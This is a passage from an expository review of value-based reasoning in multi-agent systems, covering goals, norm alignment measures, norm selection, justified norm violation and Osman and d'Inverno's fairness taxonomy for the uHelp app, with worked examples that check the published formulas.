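- An abstract goal is a list of minimum levels for certain values.
- An abstract unreachable goal adds that one of the values should be as high as possible.
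- A material goal is a particular action, in a particular state, that meets an abstract goal.
- A practical goal is the material goal that the agent is going to pursue, and it can have only one at a time.

They use the customer in the bar as their example, and call him John. He can stay thirsty, drink one lager or drink two, and his abstract goal sets minimum levels of happiness and frugality. With invented scores, and a minimum of 0.5 for both values, the options look like this:

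| Option | Happiness | Frugality | Meets the abstract goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay thirsty | 0.1 | 0.9 | No |
| One lager | 0.6 | 0.6 | Yes |
| Two lagers | 0.8 | 0.3 | No |

Drinking one lager is the only material goal, so it becomes John's practical goal. If he lowered the minimum for frugality to 0.2, drinking either one or two lagers would meet the abstract goal. An unreachable goal with happiness as its key value would then favour drinking two.

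To compare options overall, Zurek and Mokkas adjust each score for the importance of its value, then combine two scores a and b as a + b − ab. If the scores in the table already include this adjustment, staying thirsty gets 0.91, two lagers get 0.86 and one lager gets 0.84. Without the minimum levels, John would stay thirsty, because a very high score for frugality makes up for having almost no happiness.

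In this account, the agent starts with levels of value and works out which actions would reach them, whereas *States, goals and values* starts with conditions such as "thirsty", which the designer writes down along with rules for how they affect values. Starting from values lets the agent set itself a goal that nobody anticipated. According to *La VIDA* (Addison, 2025), an agent may need to do this because, if it operates for a long time in an uncertain environment, it will meet situations in which its old goals no longer apply and it has little guidance on choosing new ones. But an agent that uses Zurek and Mokkas's method has to score any new option before it can judge it. They leave open whether such scores are easier to obtain than the orderings that other models require.

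An unreachable goal may also not count as a goal. According to *Where do goals come from?* (2014), a goal specifies a particular level to reach, so general improvement, such as increasing a reward, isn't a goal in the narrow sense. By that standard, the worker who maximises Money has no goal either, because the target is always "more than now" and moves with every rise in income.

### Desires that need no reason

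A basic belief-desire-intention agent starts from a fixed set of desires. Atkinson and Bench-Capon object that "I want it because I want it" is not a satisfactory explanation. A fixed set also makes it hard to represent desires that come and go. Someone may want to visit New Orleans without wanting to live there, so the program has to remove the desire after a long enough visit and restore it if the person wants to go back.

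Rahwan and Amgoud's 2006 model lets the agent derive some desires from others. Under a desire-generation rule, an agent with certain beliefs and desires also has a further desire. For instance, an agent that wants to attend a conference in Sydney and believes that the keynote speech will be interesting might therefore want to attend the speech. Planning rules specify which desires and resources are enough to achieve another desire. The agent then weighs the worth of its desires against the cost of the resources. *A Constrained Argumentation System for Practical Reasoning* presents a similar model, in which the agent's intentions are a consistent set of desires that apply in the current state and that it has a plan to achieve.

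Desire-generation rules explain why the agent wants to hear the speech, but the explanation ends with another desire, whereas in Atkinson and Bench-Capon's model it ends with a value. They accept that something has to be taken as given, and think lasting values are a better choice for this than particular states of affairs.

The trip to New Orleans is still hard to represent in their model. A rule could state that arriving there promotes enjoyment, which would explain why the agent wants to go and doesn't need to stay. But rules in Δ compare only two states, so the program can't determine whether the visit has lasted long enough unless each state also records how long the agent has stayed.

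### How long a goal lasts

Work on agent programming has paid more attention to time. A definition meant to cover all the common types of goal comes from van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff (2008), in *Goals in Agent Systems*. They define a goal as a mental attitude that represents the courses of events an agent prefers and has chosen to put effort into bringing about. They express the main types in temporal logic, where ◇ means "at some point" and □ means "always":

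- achievement: ◇φ, so that φ holds at some point
- maintenance: □φ, so that φ always holds
- perform: ◇done(a), so that the agent carries out action a at some point
- query: ◇(Bφ ∨ B¬φ), so that the agent comes to believe either φ or its negation

In van Riemsdijk and colleagues' account, a walk taken purely for enjoyment meets a perform goal, whereas Bench-Capon and Atkinson describe it as an action without a goal. The two accounts also disagree about maintenance goals. In *States, goals and values*, a robot meets the goal of keeping its battery charged if the battery is charged now and after the next action. In the temporal version, the goal fails if the battery ever runs flat. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues find this version hard to implement because the robot has to foresee problems and sometimes refrain from acting. Their own program uses a weaker form, □(¬φ → ◇φ), in which the robot recharges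 the battery after it has run down.

In van Riemsdijk and colleagues' framework, each goal has conditions for activating, suspending or dropping it. The agent drops an achievement goal when it has succeeded or when success is no longer possible. If a plan finishes without achieving the goal, the agent makes another. This would handle part of the New Orleans case, since the agent would drop the goal of being there once it arrived. But van Riemsdijk and colleagues deliberately leave out how an agent adopts a goal. A designer could use values to determine which goals the agent adopts, and the framework's conditions to manage those goals afterwards.

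### Whether an agent needs goals

Morgan and Wyner doubt that an agent really has a goal if it only uses its values to pick each action. Their example of a farmer taking a dog, a chicken and seeds across a river shows where choosing one action at a time fails. The boat holds only the farmer and one of the three. The dog will eat the chicken if the farmer leaves them alone together, and the chicken will eat the seeds if it is left alone with them.

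Suppose the farmer has taken the chicken across and then the dog. The farmer must go back for the seeds but can't leave the dog with the chicken, so one of them must come back too. Bringing back either one loses the same amount of progress and keeps everything safe, so the values do not favour either choice when applied only to the next state. But bringing back the dog recreates an earlier position, and the farmer could ferry it back and forth forever, whereas bringing back the chicken lets the farmer take the seeds across next and then return for the chicken.

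The farmer has to look ahead to tell these options apart, but can do so without a stored goal. Atkinson and Bench-Capon illustrate this with a chess player who can force a draw immediately by repeating moves. The player could instead make a safe move, which keeps the draw available and wins if the opponent makes a mistake, or an adventurous move, which could lead to a win or a loss. Judged only by the next state, the safe move is pointless because it takes time and promotes nothing, whereas the draw saves time and the adventurous move is exciting. If the player looks further ahead, the safe move offers a chance to win, and so gain satisfaction, with no risk of losing. A player who cares more about satisfaction than time therefore has a reason to accept the delay. The program can find this reason from the values promoted along each path, without storing "win" as a goal.

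A stored goal adds persistence. If the boat sinks, a farmer who has only a list of crossings has nothing left to do, but one who has the goal of getting everything across can look for a bridge. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues also point out that an agent with explicit goals can adopt new ones when its owner or another agent asks. An observer might still find it useful to say that the first farmer has a goal. Braubach and Pokahr (2009), in *A Property-based Approach for Characterizing Goals*, abandon the attempt to strictly separate goals from other things, and treat goals as a tool for analysing and specifying systems. That is reasonable for a person describing a program, but the two farmers would still behave differently after the boat sank.

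Goals don't have to come from the agent's own values. In an example from *Value-based Practical Reasoning* (Luo, Liao and Gabbay, 2022), a user sends a robot to a pharmacy, and the robot uses its values only to choose a route. It ranks safety first, then keeping itself in good condition, then privacy. The first route cuts through a neighbour's garden, which demotes privacy. The second respects privacy but crosses the road away from the crosswalk, which demotes safety. The third respects privacy and uses the crosswalk, but the robot has to step in water, which is bad for its condition. Under the paper's rules, the robot chooses the third route because the argument that it promotes safety defeats the objection that the robot would get wet.

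However, the robot has an argument for a route only if some step on it promotes a value. A route that led to the pharmacy but promoted no value would have no argument in its favour, even if it harmed nothing. To give the robot a reason to take it, the designer would have to count fetching the medicine as promoting a value, such as the user's health.

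## Norms and how they are tied to values

The robot sent to the pharmacy uses the crosswalk because it ranks safety first. People often use a crosswalk because of a rule about where to cross. The rule saves them from judging the traffic at every road, and it lets drivers know where to expect them. Researchers on multi-agent systems use the word "norm" for several kinds of rule, which differ in what happens when an agent breaks them.

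### What it means to break a norm

A norm needs a group. Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues (2013), in *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, point out that an agent alone may develop regular patterns of behaviour, but these would be habits. Norms, on their account, exist by a kind of joint agreement and don't physically constrain anyone. The description of the 2007 Dagstuhl research seminar *Normative Multi-agent Systems* likewise requires that agents can decide whether to follow the norms. For the same seminar, Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2007) set aside the looser use of "norm" for a practice that is merely widespread in a group.

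Bench-Capon and Modgil observe in *When and How to Violate Norms* that many programs nevertheless enforce norms by deleting the prohibited actions. The table shows five ways to represent the rule at Trevor's university that staff should take trains instead of planes.

| Form of the rule | At the university | If Trevor wants to fly |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Staff must not fly | He can fly, and the program records a violation |
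| Rule with a sanction | Staff caught flying pay £100 | He can fly and risk the charge |
| Convention | Staff take the train and expect colleagues to do the same | He can fly, but he disappoints his colleagues and may weaken the convention |
| Changed outcome | The booking system adds £100 to every air fare | He can fly, but he can't avoid paying |
| Removed action | The booking system sells no air tickets | He can't fly |

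Programmers usually express a plain prohibition in deontic logic, the logic of what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden. In this logic "Trevor must not fly" and "Trevor flies" can both be true, so a program can recognise a violation, but the logic attaches no penalty to it.

A sanction can work as compensation or as a deterrent. Bench-Capon and Modgil give library fines as an example of compensation, where the library accepts a late return if the borrower pays. If the university spends Trevor's £100 on repairing the damage from his flight, it may have no further complaint. But if it meant the charge as a deterrent, he has still done wrong after paying. The sum may be the same in both cases, so a program that stores only the sum has no record of whether Trevor bought permission or broke a rule.

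### Norms that change what actions do

Sierra and colleagues define a norm as a logical formula that specifies when agents can or cannot perform an action and what results from it. Applying norms to a transition system gives a "normative world", whose transitions and states may differ from those of the original. Their example is a 20% income tax, which changes the state that follows when someone receives a salary. Someone who had x ends up with x + 0.8 × salary instead of x + salary, so a person with £1,000 who earns £2,000 would have £2,600 instead of £3,000.

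*Value-Alignment Equilibrium in Multiagent Systems* (Montes and Sierra, 2020) uses a narrower definition, in which norms only remove transitions. The tax would not count as a norm under this definition, because it creates an outcome that the original world did not contain.

Neither definition accounts for tax evasion. Sierra and colleagues assume that an agent's action changes the state only if it complies with the rules, so a tax gets the same score whether or not people pay it. To represent evasion, a designer would have to add "hide income" as a separate action.

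The score measures how well a norm n serves a value v for a particular agent. It uses Prf(s, s′), the agent's preference score from −1 to 1 for moving from state s to state s′. A path is a sequence of transitions, each starting in the state where the previous one ended. The alignment of n with v is the average over every step of every path in the normative world:

alignment(n, v) = (sum of Prf(s, s′) over all steps of all paths) ÷ (total number of steps)

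Suppose a normative world has two paths of two steps each. The preference changes are 0.5 and 0.1 on one path, and −0.2 and 0.4 on the other. They add up to 0.8 over four steps, so the alignment is 0.2. A positive result means the norm tends to move the world towards states the agent prefers. To compare two norms, the program subtracts one alignment from the other.

Because the formula averages changes, a norm scores well for improving conditions, not for keeping them good. In *Measuring Value Alignment*, Barez and Torr (2023) apply a version of it to a self-driving car. The norm "always drive slowly" keeps the car safe throughout and scores 0 for safety, while "drive fast when safe" scores about −0.22. This ordering is sensible, but a norm that kept the car permanently in danger would also score 0, since nothing would change.

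Montes and Sierra avoid this with a function for equality that depends only on the state reached. A step that ends in perfect equality scores 1, even if the agents were already equal. However, the function can no longer be read as a preference between two states, because an agent would then prefer an equal state to that same state.

### Taxing the prisoner's dilemma

Sierra and colleagues test their measure on the iterated prisoner's dilemma, where each player cooperates or defects in every round. They compare no tax with an incremental tax, which takes 3 from a gain of 6 and 5 from a gain of 9, and with a flat tax of one third. The players keep these amounts after tax:

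| Choices in a round | No tax | Incremental tax | Flat tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 6 each | 3 each | 4 each |
| One defects | 9 for the defector, 0 for the other | 4 and 0 | 6 and 0 |
| Both defect | 3 each | 3 each | 2 each |

The program samples 20,000 games of ten rounds. In most set-ups, one player always makes the same choice and the other chooses at random. The first player judges the results by one of four functions, which range from a strict preference for equality to concern only for personal gain.

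The strict function ranks the incremental tax first whenever one player's choice is fixed. The two functions that mix equality with gain rank all three tax systems equally, except when the second player always defects and the first chooses at random, in which case both favour the incremental tax. For a player who cares only about gain, having no tax ranks first or ties for first. When both players choose at random, Sierra and colleagues report no difference between the tax systems under any of the functions.

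The advantage of the incremental tax can be small. Suppose that the first player always cooperates and the second does so in five rounds out of ten. They finish with 30 and 75 without tax, and with 15 and 35 under the incremental tax. Inequality, the gap divided by the larger total, is 0.6 without the tax and 0.57 with it. For the strict function, the changes along a path add up to the difference between its first and last states, so the alignments of the two games are −0.06 and −0.057. The tax takes half of the first player's money and slightly more than half of the second's, and removes it from the game.

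Some of the reported results don't follow from the formula if the players start with nothing. The flat tax multiplies every gain by two thirds, and all four functions use ratios, so it can't affect any score. Yet the paper ranks it below no tax in some setups for the player who cares only about gain. The tie between random players is also wrong for the strict function. They earn the same on average, but one usually finishes ahead. After ten rounds, the expected inequality is about 0.28 without tax and 0.23 with the incremental tax. This difference is larger than the one that puts the incremental tax first when a player always cooperates.

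The experiment also leaves out how players would respond to the tax. Under the incremental tax, each player gets 3 whether both cooperate or both defect, so they lose their joint reason to cooperate. Sierra and colleagues assume that norms work through incentives, but the players in the experiment choose at random, so incentives don't affect their choices.

### Do all paths count equally?

The formula gives every path the same weight per step, however likely it is. Sierra and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic and adopt it for simplicity. Equal weighting can change whether a norm appears beneficial or harmful. Suppose a norm lets cyclists use a shortcut. In 99% of cases they arrive a little more safely, which scores 0.1, and in 1% they crash, which scores −0.9. The norm scores −0.4 if the two paths count equally, but 0.09 if they are weighted by probability.

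The result also depends on in how much detail the designer describes the world. If the model distinguishes crashing into a wall from crashing into a hedge, there are two bad paths and one good one, and the average falls to −0.57, even though the short cut is no more dangerous than before.

Barez and Torr average the steps within each path before averaging the paths. In the example with two paths of equal length, this again gives 0.2. But if one path has a single step that scores 0.6 and another has three steps that each score 0, the original formula gives 0.15 and theirs gives 0.3. They list probabilities for the car's transitions, such as 0.6 for an accident if it drives fast in an unsafe state, but their formula doesn't use them. They suggest adding path probabilities as an extension.

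Montes and Sierra come closer to this by giving each player a strategy and sampling the resulting games, so common paths appear more often in the sample. Their function for personal gain scores a round −1, −1/3, 1/3 or 1, depending on whether the player receives 0, 3, 6 or 9. Each player has an alignment of 1/3 if both always cooperate and −1/3 if both always defect. The norms are the same in both cases, so the score depends on how the agents behave as well as on the norms. This matters more when a program designs norms as well as judging them, as in *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems* (Montes and Sierra, 2021), which uses the same measure to guide the search.

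### Choosing a set of norms

Another approach starts from a list of candidate norms and how much each one promotes each value. *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2018) represents a norm by a deontic operator, the agents it applies to, and an action. The program looks for the set of norms that best supports the preferred values, and the set must not contain norms that conflict or are redundant. The program can also take a budget into account.

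In their example, an airport could let all passengers cross the border without further steps, make them register their passports, or make them fill in a form. It could also require the form only from locals or only from visitors. The designers list a conflict between free crossing and requiring the form from everyone, but not between free crossing and requiring it only from locals. Because the program detects only listed conflicts, it may choose the second pair, even though the two rules seem to conflict for locals in the same way.

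The 2018 method takes the degrees of promotion as given. Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms*, derive them from moral judgements of actions. For each value, one number from −1 to 1 records how praiseworthy it is to perform an action, and another records how praiseworthy it is to skip it. An obligation promotes the value by half the difference:

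(praise for performing − praise for skipping) ÷ 2

A prohibition gets the same number as the obligation, but with the opposite sign. A permission gets a fraction of the obligation's number, and the designer chooses the fraction.

Their example concerns agents who find rubbish in their way. For civility, removing it scores 0.8 and leaving it scores 0, so an obligation to remove it promotes civility by 0.4. For timeliness, removing it scores −0.5 and leaving it scores 0.5, so the obligation demotes timeliness by 0.5. Civility ranks higher, so the program gives it a weight of 2 and timeliness a weight of 1.

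| Candidate norm | Civility | Timeliness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents must remove rubbish in their way | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| Agents must remove all rubbish they see | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| Agents may kick rubbish aside | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The program chooses the first norm, but any weight for civility above 1 would fit the same ranking, and the choice depends on the weight. With a weight of 1.2, every total is negative and the program chooses no norm. With a weight of 6, it chooses to make agents remove all the rubbish they see. The choice also depends on the list of candidates. Nobody proposed a prohibition on kicking rubbish, which would score 1 with the original weights, more than any norm in the table.

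Serramia and colleagues also apply the method to the 2017 European Values Study, a survey of citizens' values, to consider whether Sweden, Albania and the Czech Republic should permit or prohibit adoption by homosexual couples and divorce. They use two values, religion and permissiveness. The weight of religion is the share of respondents who call it important (72% in Albania, 31% in Sweden and 22% in the Czech Republic), and the rest of the weight goes to permissiveness. The judgements come from the average answers of religious and non-religious respondents to questions about divorce and about homosexual couples as parents. The program recommends permitting both in Sweden and the Czech Republic, and prohibiting both in Albania.

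The values contribute nothing to this result. Multiplying each group's average answer by its share of the respondents and adding the products gives the average answer of the whole sample, however the respondents are grouped. The survey also asks whether divorce can be justified, not whether the law should allow it, and someone who thinks divorce is always wrong may still oppose a ban.

In *Value-aligned AI*, Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar themselves criticise numerical selection. They find it hard to specify how much each norm promotes each value, and they worry that several mediocre norms can outscore a good one. For example, four norms that each score 0.3 for minor values would beat one norm that scores 1 for the most important value. They prefer to compare norms by the most preferred values they promote, without adding numbers. But many small benefits are sometimes worth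 more than one large one. A method without numbers can't represent those cases, for the same reason that the house buyer who ranked costs first could never buy a house.

### When an agent should break a norm

These methods use values to choose norms, which the agents then follow. Bench-Capon and Modgil want agents to keep using values after the norms are chosen, because no rule-maker can foresee every situation. For example, bollards that keep vehicles out of a park to protect visitors also keep out an ambulance when a visitor has a heart attack, endangering someone they were meant to protect. A fine for driving into the park has a similar defect, because it gives the ambulance driver a reason to stay out.

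One view of norms comes from the philosopher R. M. Hare. On this view, people think hard about an important moral question, then keep the answer in a general form so that they needn't repeat the work. Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Addressing Moral Problems Through Practical Reasoning*, likewise treat moral reasoning as deciding what to do in a particular situation, and norms may emerge from that reasoning. An agent follows a norm in ordinary cases because the norm serves certain values, and returns to those values when the case is unusual.

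In *Norms and Extended Argumentation Frameworks*, Bench-Capon and Modgil represent exceptions by letting arguments attack the attacks between other arguments. For example, if a park forbids vehicles, the argument based on that rule attacks the argument for driving in. An argument based on an emergency can block that attack without defeating the rule, which still applies to other vehicles.

Their main example of a violation involves a British driver who finds a stationary obstacle in the left-hand lane while another car approaches. Each driver can continue, slow down, stop, change lane or mount the pavement, which gives 25 joint actions. The relevant values are each driver's progress and safety, and the safety of pedestrians.

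- Continuing or slowing down in the left-hand lane ends in a collision with the obstacle, which demotes both the driver's progress and safety.
- Stopping keeps the driver safe but demotes progress.
- Changing lane causes a head-on crash if the other driver continues or merely slows down. If the other driver stops, it costs only that driver's progress.
- Mounting the pavement puts pedestrians at risk.

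Most drivers should therefore stop. If no car is coming, changing lane restores progress and endangers nobody, so it is better than stopping or driving on the pavement. The values determine both whether to break the rule and how. The example is easy because the law generally lets drivers pass an obstruction. Bench-Capon and Modgil deliberately count such exceptions as violations.

A reckless driver who ranked progress above safety could use the same reasoning to justify pulling out in front of the approaching car. Bench-Capon and Modgil therefore require an acceptable ranking of values, and suggest deriving it from court decisions and moral stories. In the fable of the ant and the grasshopper, the ant works all summer while the grasshopper sings, and in winter the ant refuses to share its food. The refusal is hard to defend if it promotes only the ant's pleasure, because the grasshopper's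 life is at stake. It is easier to defend if it promotes justice, since the community needs its members to work in summer. But in the parable of the Prodigal Son, a father in a similar position provides the food, which suggests that mercy ranks above justice, so someone has to choose between the rankings the two stories support.

Violations can also do harm that a single case may not reveal. The approaching driver relies on others to keep left, and can rely on them less if they all decide for themselves when the rule applies. Punishment helps to maintain a norm, but it also discourages justified violations. An authority could excuse these, but only if it agrees that they were justified. Bench-Capon and Modgil mention Gandhi and Mandela as dissidents whose authorities did not agree.

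### Whether values or norms come first

If values justify norms and also determine when to break them, an agent with unlimited time and foresight would seem to need only values. Norms would save it effort and help it coordinate with others. Coordination matters a lot, because valuing safety gives nobody a reason to drive on the left until other people do. Once they do, though, safety is still the reason to keep left.

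The main reply is that duties and rights limit what an agent may do to promote its values. Suppose an agent could cause two other agents to keep their promises by breaking one of its own. If keeping promises is a value to promote, the agent should break its promise, because more promises will be kept. But if the agent has a duty to keep its own promises, it must keep this one.

A right limits choices in a similar way. The program that recommended a ban on divorce in Albania compared the scores of a permission and a prohibition. A right to divorce would remove the prohibition before scoring, however many respondents disapproved of divorce. Serramia and colleagues' program has a variable for each norm, equal to 1 if it selects the norm and 0 if it does not, so the designer can implement the right simply by fixing the prohibition's variable at 0.

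Someone who thinks values come first can express the duty as a value, but that value would itself be a duty. The program for the journey to Paris treated Trevor's comfort and Katie's comfort as separate values, so an agent could likewise rank "I keep my promises" above "others keep theirs", and it would then keep its promise. This value is a duty because it concerns only the agent's own conduct and no number of other people's kept promises can outweigh it.

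Few duties and rights hold in every emergency, though. Bench-Capon and Modgil cite Thomas Aquinas, who held that a person in urgent need may lawfully take another's property if there is no other remedy. Even then, a right may have some force. In the case of Hal and Carla, ranking life above property explains why Hal may take the insulin, but not why he has to pay for it. His duty to pay needed a separate argument based on Carla's property rights.

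So neither order of priority fits every norm. The rule about driving on the left exists to serve safety and progress, so an agent can reasonably set it aside when it serves neither. A right to divorce partly protects people from what others value, so an agent should not set it aside just because a ranking or an average favours doing so. Deontic logic can express both norms with the same operators, so the designer has to record separately whether an agent may weigh a norm against values.

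## Turning a moral word into a condition a machine can test

A university's booking system can detect a flight, but it can't detect unfairness until somebody specifies what unfairness looks like in the data. A value's grounding is the link from its name to conditions or measurements that a program can evaluate. Rules for what promotes a value supply part of this link, as do the chains of influence that connect a perspective such as comfort to attributes that someone can look up. A program can also learn a grounding from people's choices, and *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) defines a grounding as a set of orderings, one for each value. In *A Computational Framework for Human Values*, Osman and d'Inverno (2024) describe a structure that people can write by hand and that keeps every step between the moral word and the test.

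### From the word to the test

Osman and d'Inverno represent a value as a taxonomy, V = (N, E, I). N is a set of nodes, E is a set of links from more general nodes to more specific ones, and I gives the importance of each node or leaves it undefined. In their examples, importance runs from −1, for something people oppose, to 1, for something they care about as much as possible.

A node can be a label, such as "fairness" or "reciprocity", or a property, which is a condition a program can check in a given state of the world. Properties appear only at the ends of branches, but a branch can also end in a label that nobody has worked out how to test yet.

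The main example comes from uHelp, an app developed at the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute in Barcelona. People use it to find someone in their social network who can cover a shift at work or lend them chairs for a party. Fairness came up in design meetings with potential users, and its taxonomy looks like this:

- Fairness
  - Reciprocity
    - Balanced give and take
      - p₁: a member's requests for help are in proportion to their offers
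      - p₂: a member's requests are in proportion to the times they were chosen to help
  - Fair treatment
    - Balanced division of labour
      - p₃: tasks are spread evenly among the volunteers
    - Fair reward (no test yet)

A label can have more than one parent. "Equal treatment", for example, can be a reading of both social justice and equality. The tests can also concern actions rather than outcomes. A designer who thinks lying is never acceptable could use a property that depends only on whether anyone lied.

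### Two communities and one value

The first group to use the app was a community of single parents. They wanted to stop members from constantly asking for help without offering any, so they understood fairness as balanced give and take. A second group supported older people, who would mostly ask for help and weren't expected to volunteer. Balanced give and take would have counted most of them as unfair. This group cared instead about dividing the work evenly among the volunteers.

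Osman and d'Inverno add the second reading to the taxonomy and let each group set its own importances. The group supporting older people gives p₁ and p₂ an importance of 0 and p₃ an importance of 0.9. In another example, the single parents like the new reading and give p₁ an importance of 0.8 and p₃ an importance of 0.7.

The taxonomy shows which branch of fairness the groups disagree about, while a ranking of values would not reveal that disagreement. A taxonomy could do the same for the dispute over fairness and tax cuts, but the app is an easier case because each community can have its own settings, whereas a country needs one tax system. Osman and d'Inverno hold that there is no universal taxonomy for fairness, and they leave open how a group should agree on a taxonomy.

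### Checking the tests

Osman and d'Inverno describe balanced give and take as not asking for more help than one volunteers. They then define p₁ by this formula:

requests ÷ offers > 1

The inequality points the wrong way, since the ratio is above 1 for members who ask more often than they offer. The formula for how far a member satisfies p₁ has the same error. If R is the ratio, the score is R − 1 when R is at most 1, and (R − 1) ÷ (the largest possible R − 1) otherwise. With a largest possible ratio of 10, three members would get these results:

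| Member | Requests | Offers | Ratio | Passes the printed test? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly asks | 10 | 1 | 10 | Yes | 1 |
| Asks and offers equally | 5 | 5 | 1 | No | 0 |
| Mostly offers | 1 | 10 | 0.1 | No | −0.9 |

The formula gives a perfect score to the greedy member whom the single parents wanted to stop. Osman and d'Inverno present it as a simple illustration, so it isn't evidence of a fault in the app, but it does show a weakness in their division of labour, in which users agree on the concepts and engineers define the properties. Users who would object at once to a rule favouring greedy members may not notice an inequality written the wrong way round.

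The obvious correction is requests ≤ offers. This excludes the greedy members, but it still doesn't test for balance, because a member who gives constantly and never asks for anything also passes. If members can offer help only in reply to a request, and the app blocks any request that would break the rule, nobody can make the first request. The designer therefore has to allow everyone a few requests in advance, and the idea of fairness doesn't determine how many.

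If one volunteer answers each request, everybody passes the corrected version of p₂ only when each member has been chosen exactly as often as they have asked for help. The total number of requests equals the total number of times that members were chosen, so one member can be ahead only if another is behind. Osman and d'Inverno point out that under p₂ the app would also stop people from asking for help if they volunteer repeatedly but are never chosen. They imagine a designer adding p₁, which counts offers instead, to address this. But a member could then pass by offering help only when someone else is sure to be chosen.

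The test for an even workload, p₃, compares the actual distribution of tasks with an equal one, and a volunteer group passes if the difference is below a threshold, ε. One way to measure the difference is the share of tasks that would have to change hands to make the workload equal, which is a version of the earth mover's distance that Osman and d'Inverno suggest. Suppose three volunteers do twelve tasks. If they do 5, 4 and 3, one task would have to move, so the difference is about 0.08. If they do 10, 1 and 1, six would have to move, so the difference is 0.5. With ε at 0.1, only the first split passes, and with ε at 0.05, neither does.

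This test also gives the group the worst possible score after the first task, because one volunteer has done all the work. And it only counts tasks, so an afternoon at the hospital counts the same as carrying a bag upstairs. "Fair reward" is in the taxonomy because some tasks are more demanding than others, but it has no test, so it can't affect the result.

### What changed between versions

*A computational framework of human values for ethical AI* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2023) is a preprint that originally presented an earlier version of the framework. In February 2026, they replaced it with the text of the 2024 conference paper, making no substantive changes to that text. All of these versions contain the reversed inequality.

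The revision also brings two other changes from the conference paper into the preprint. One adds a minus sign that was missing from the score for p₃. Without it, a group in which one volunteer did everything scored 1 in the 2023 version, the same as a group with a perfectly equal workload.

The other concerns the group supporting older people, which the 2023 version only imagines. There the group gives p₁ and p₂ an importance of −0.5, which means that it opposes balanced give and take. In the later version the importance is 0, so the group merely doesn't care about it. To see the effect, take the formula for how well a group's behaviour aligns with a value:

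alignment = (sum of importance × satisfaction over the properties) ÷ (number of properties)

Suppose the older members give as much help as they receive, the volunteers share the work equally, and all three properties are fully satisfied. With the 2023 importances, the alignment is (−0.5 − 0.5 + 0.9) ÷ 3, or about −0.03, so the group would count as slightly unfair because its older members helped others. With the later importances, the result is 0.3, which at least has the right sign.

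The group still gets a low score even though it does everything it considers fair, because the formula divides by the number of properties, including the two that the group regards as irrelevant. Osman and d'Inverno avoid this in their own example, where p₁ has an importance of 1 and a satisfaction of 0.5, and p₃ has an importance of 0.5 and a satisfaction of 0.9. They report an alignment of 0.475, which is 0.95 divided by 2, so they left out p₂. With p₂ included at an importance of 0, the alignment would be 0.32. They describe removing irrelevant branches as an optional step that makes the diagram easier to read, but here it raises the score by half.

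Dividing by the total importance instead of the number of properties would solve this, because irrelevant properties would drop out by themselves. It would also let a group that fully satisfies its own idea of fairness score 1. Under the published formula, the group in the example could never score more than 0.75, simply because it cares less about p₃ than about p₁. (If some importances are negative, the divisor should be the total of their sizes without the signs.)

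### How important is fairness?

Osman and d'Inverno also want the importance of a value to be consistent with the importance of its readings. If a community cares little about every reading of fairness, it can't care a lot about fairness. They call this coherence, and require a parent's importance to be an aggregate of its children's. The aggregate has to meet three conditions:

- The order of the children makes no difference.
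- If all the children have the same importance, the parent has it too.
- Raising a child's importance never lowers the parent's.

A parent's importance then always lies between that of its least important child and that of its most important child. Many functions meet the conditions, and Osman and d'Inverno choose the simple average.

Suppose a community recognizes two readings of fairness and gives each an importance of 0.8. The importance of fairness is their average, which is also 0.8. The community then discovers a third reading, which it considers minor, and gives it 0.2. The importance of fairness falls to (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.2) ÷ 3 = 0.6, although nobody cares less about fairness. If the importance of privacy is 0.7, fairness now ranks below it.

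A different kind of average wouldn't help much. By the second condition, three readings at 0.8 would give fairness 0.8. If lowering one of them to 0.2 makes any difference, fairness must fall below 0.8, its value with only two readings. To avoid this, the function has to ignore the minor reading. Giving the parent the importance of its most important child does this and meets all three conditions. Fairness would then stay at 0.8 however many minor readings people found, but a community's opposition to one reading would have no effect as long as it supported another.

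The group supporting older people has a similar problem. Osman and d'Inverno write that fairness inherits the 0.9 importance of the even workload. *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024) sets out their algorithm in full, and that algorithm gives fairness 0.45 instead. It averages 0.9 for fair treatment with 0 for reciprocity, whose two tests both have an importance of 0. Rejecting one idea of fairness therefore halves the importance of fairness itself. Fairness would get 0.9 only if the program removed the reciprocity branch before calculating, but the algorithm removes branches afterwards.

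The algorithm can also work downwards, from a value to readings whose importance nobody has specified. If fairness has an importance of 0.8 and one of its two readings has 0.2, the other needs 2 × 0.8 − 0.2 = 1.4 for the two to average 0.8. That exceeds the scale's maximum of 1, and the published algorithm doesn't check for it. If the community has specified every number and a value's importance isn't the average of its readings' importance, the program reports an error and stops. It would therefore reject a community that gives fairness 0.8 and its three readings 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2, which average 0.6, even though that is a sensible way to describe its views.

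Osman and d'Inverno support averaging by pointing out that Schwartz also calculates the importance of a broad value, such as universalism, as the average of its specific values. But in Schwartz's survey everybody answers the same questions, and each answer is a separate indication of how strongly the person holds the underlying motivation, so averaging reduces the effect of any one badly worded question. The readings in a taxonomy can instead be alternatives, so someone who rejects reciprocity as an account of fairness in a particular community has given no sign of caring less about fairness there.

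None of this affects the alignment score, which uses only the importance of the properties. The numbers higher up matter when a program compares one value with another, such as when it decides whether an attack succeeds in a value-based argumentation framework. A designer who needs that ranking would do better to ask people how much they care about fairness than to calculate it from the list of readings.

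### From values to norms to requirements

The score needs only the properties, but Osman and d'Inverno say people need the labels too, to discuss what a value means. When the second community rejected balanced give and take, it needed to know that this was meant as an interpretation of fairness so that it could propose a replacement. From the tests alone, it would have learned only that the app compared requests with offers.

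Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology, uses a hierarchy with three levels for a similar purpose. Values are at the top, norms are in the middle, and design requirements are at the bottom. Going down the hierarchy, each level makes the one above more specific. Going up, it explains what each item is for. For the single parents' app, it might contain:

- Value: fairness
- Norm: members should not ask for more help than they offer
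- Design requirement: the app rejects a new request from a member whose requests already equal their offers

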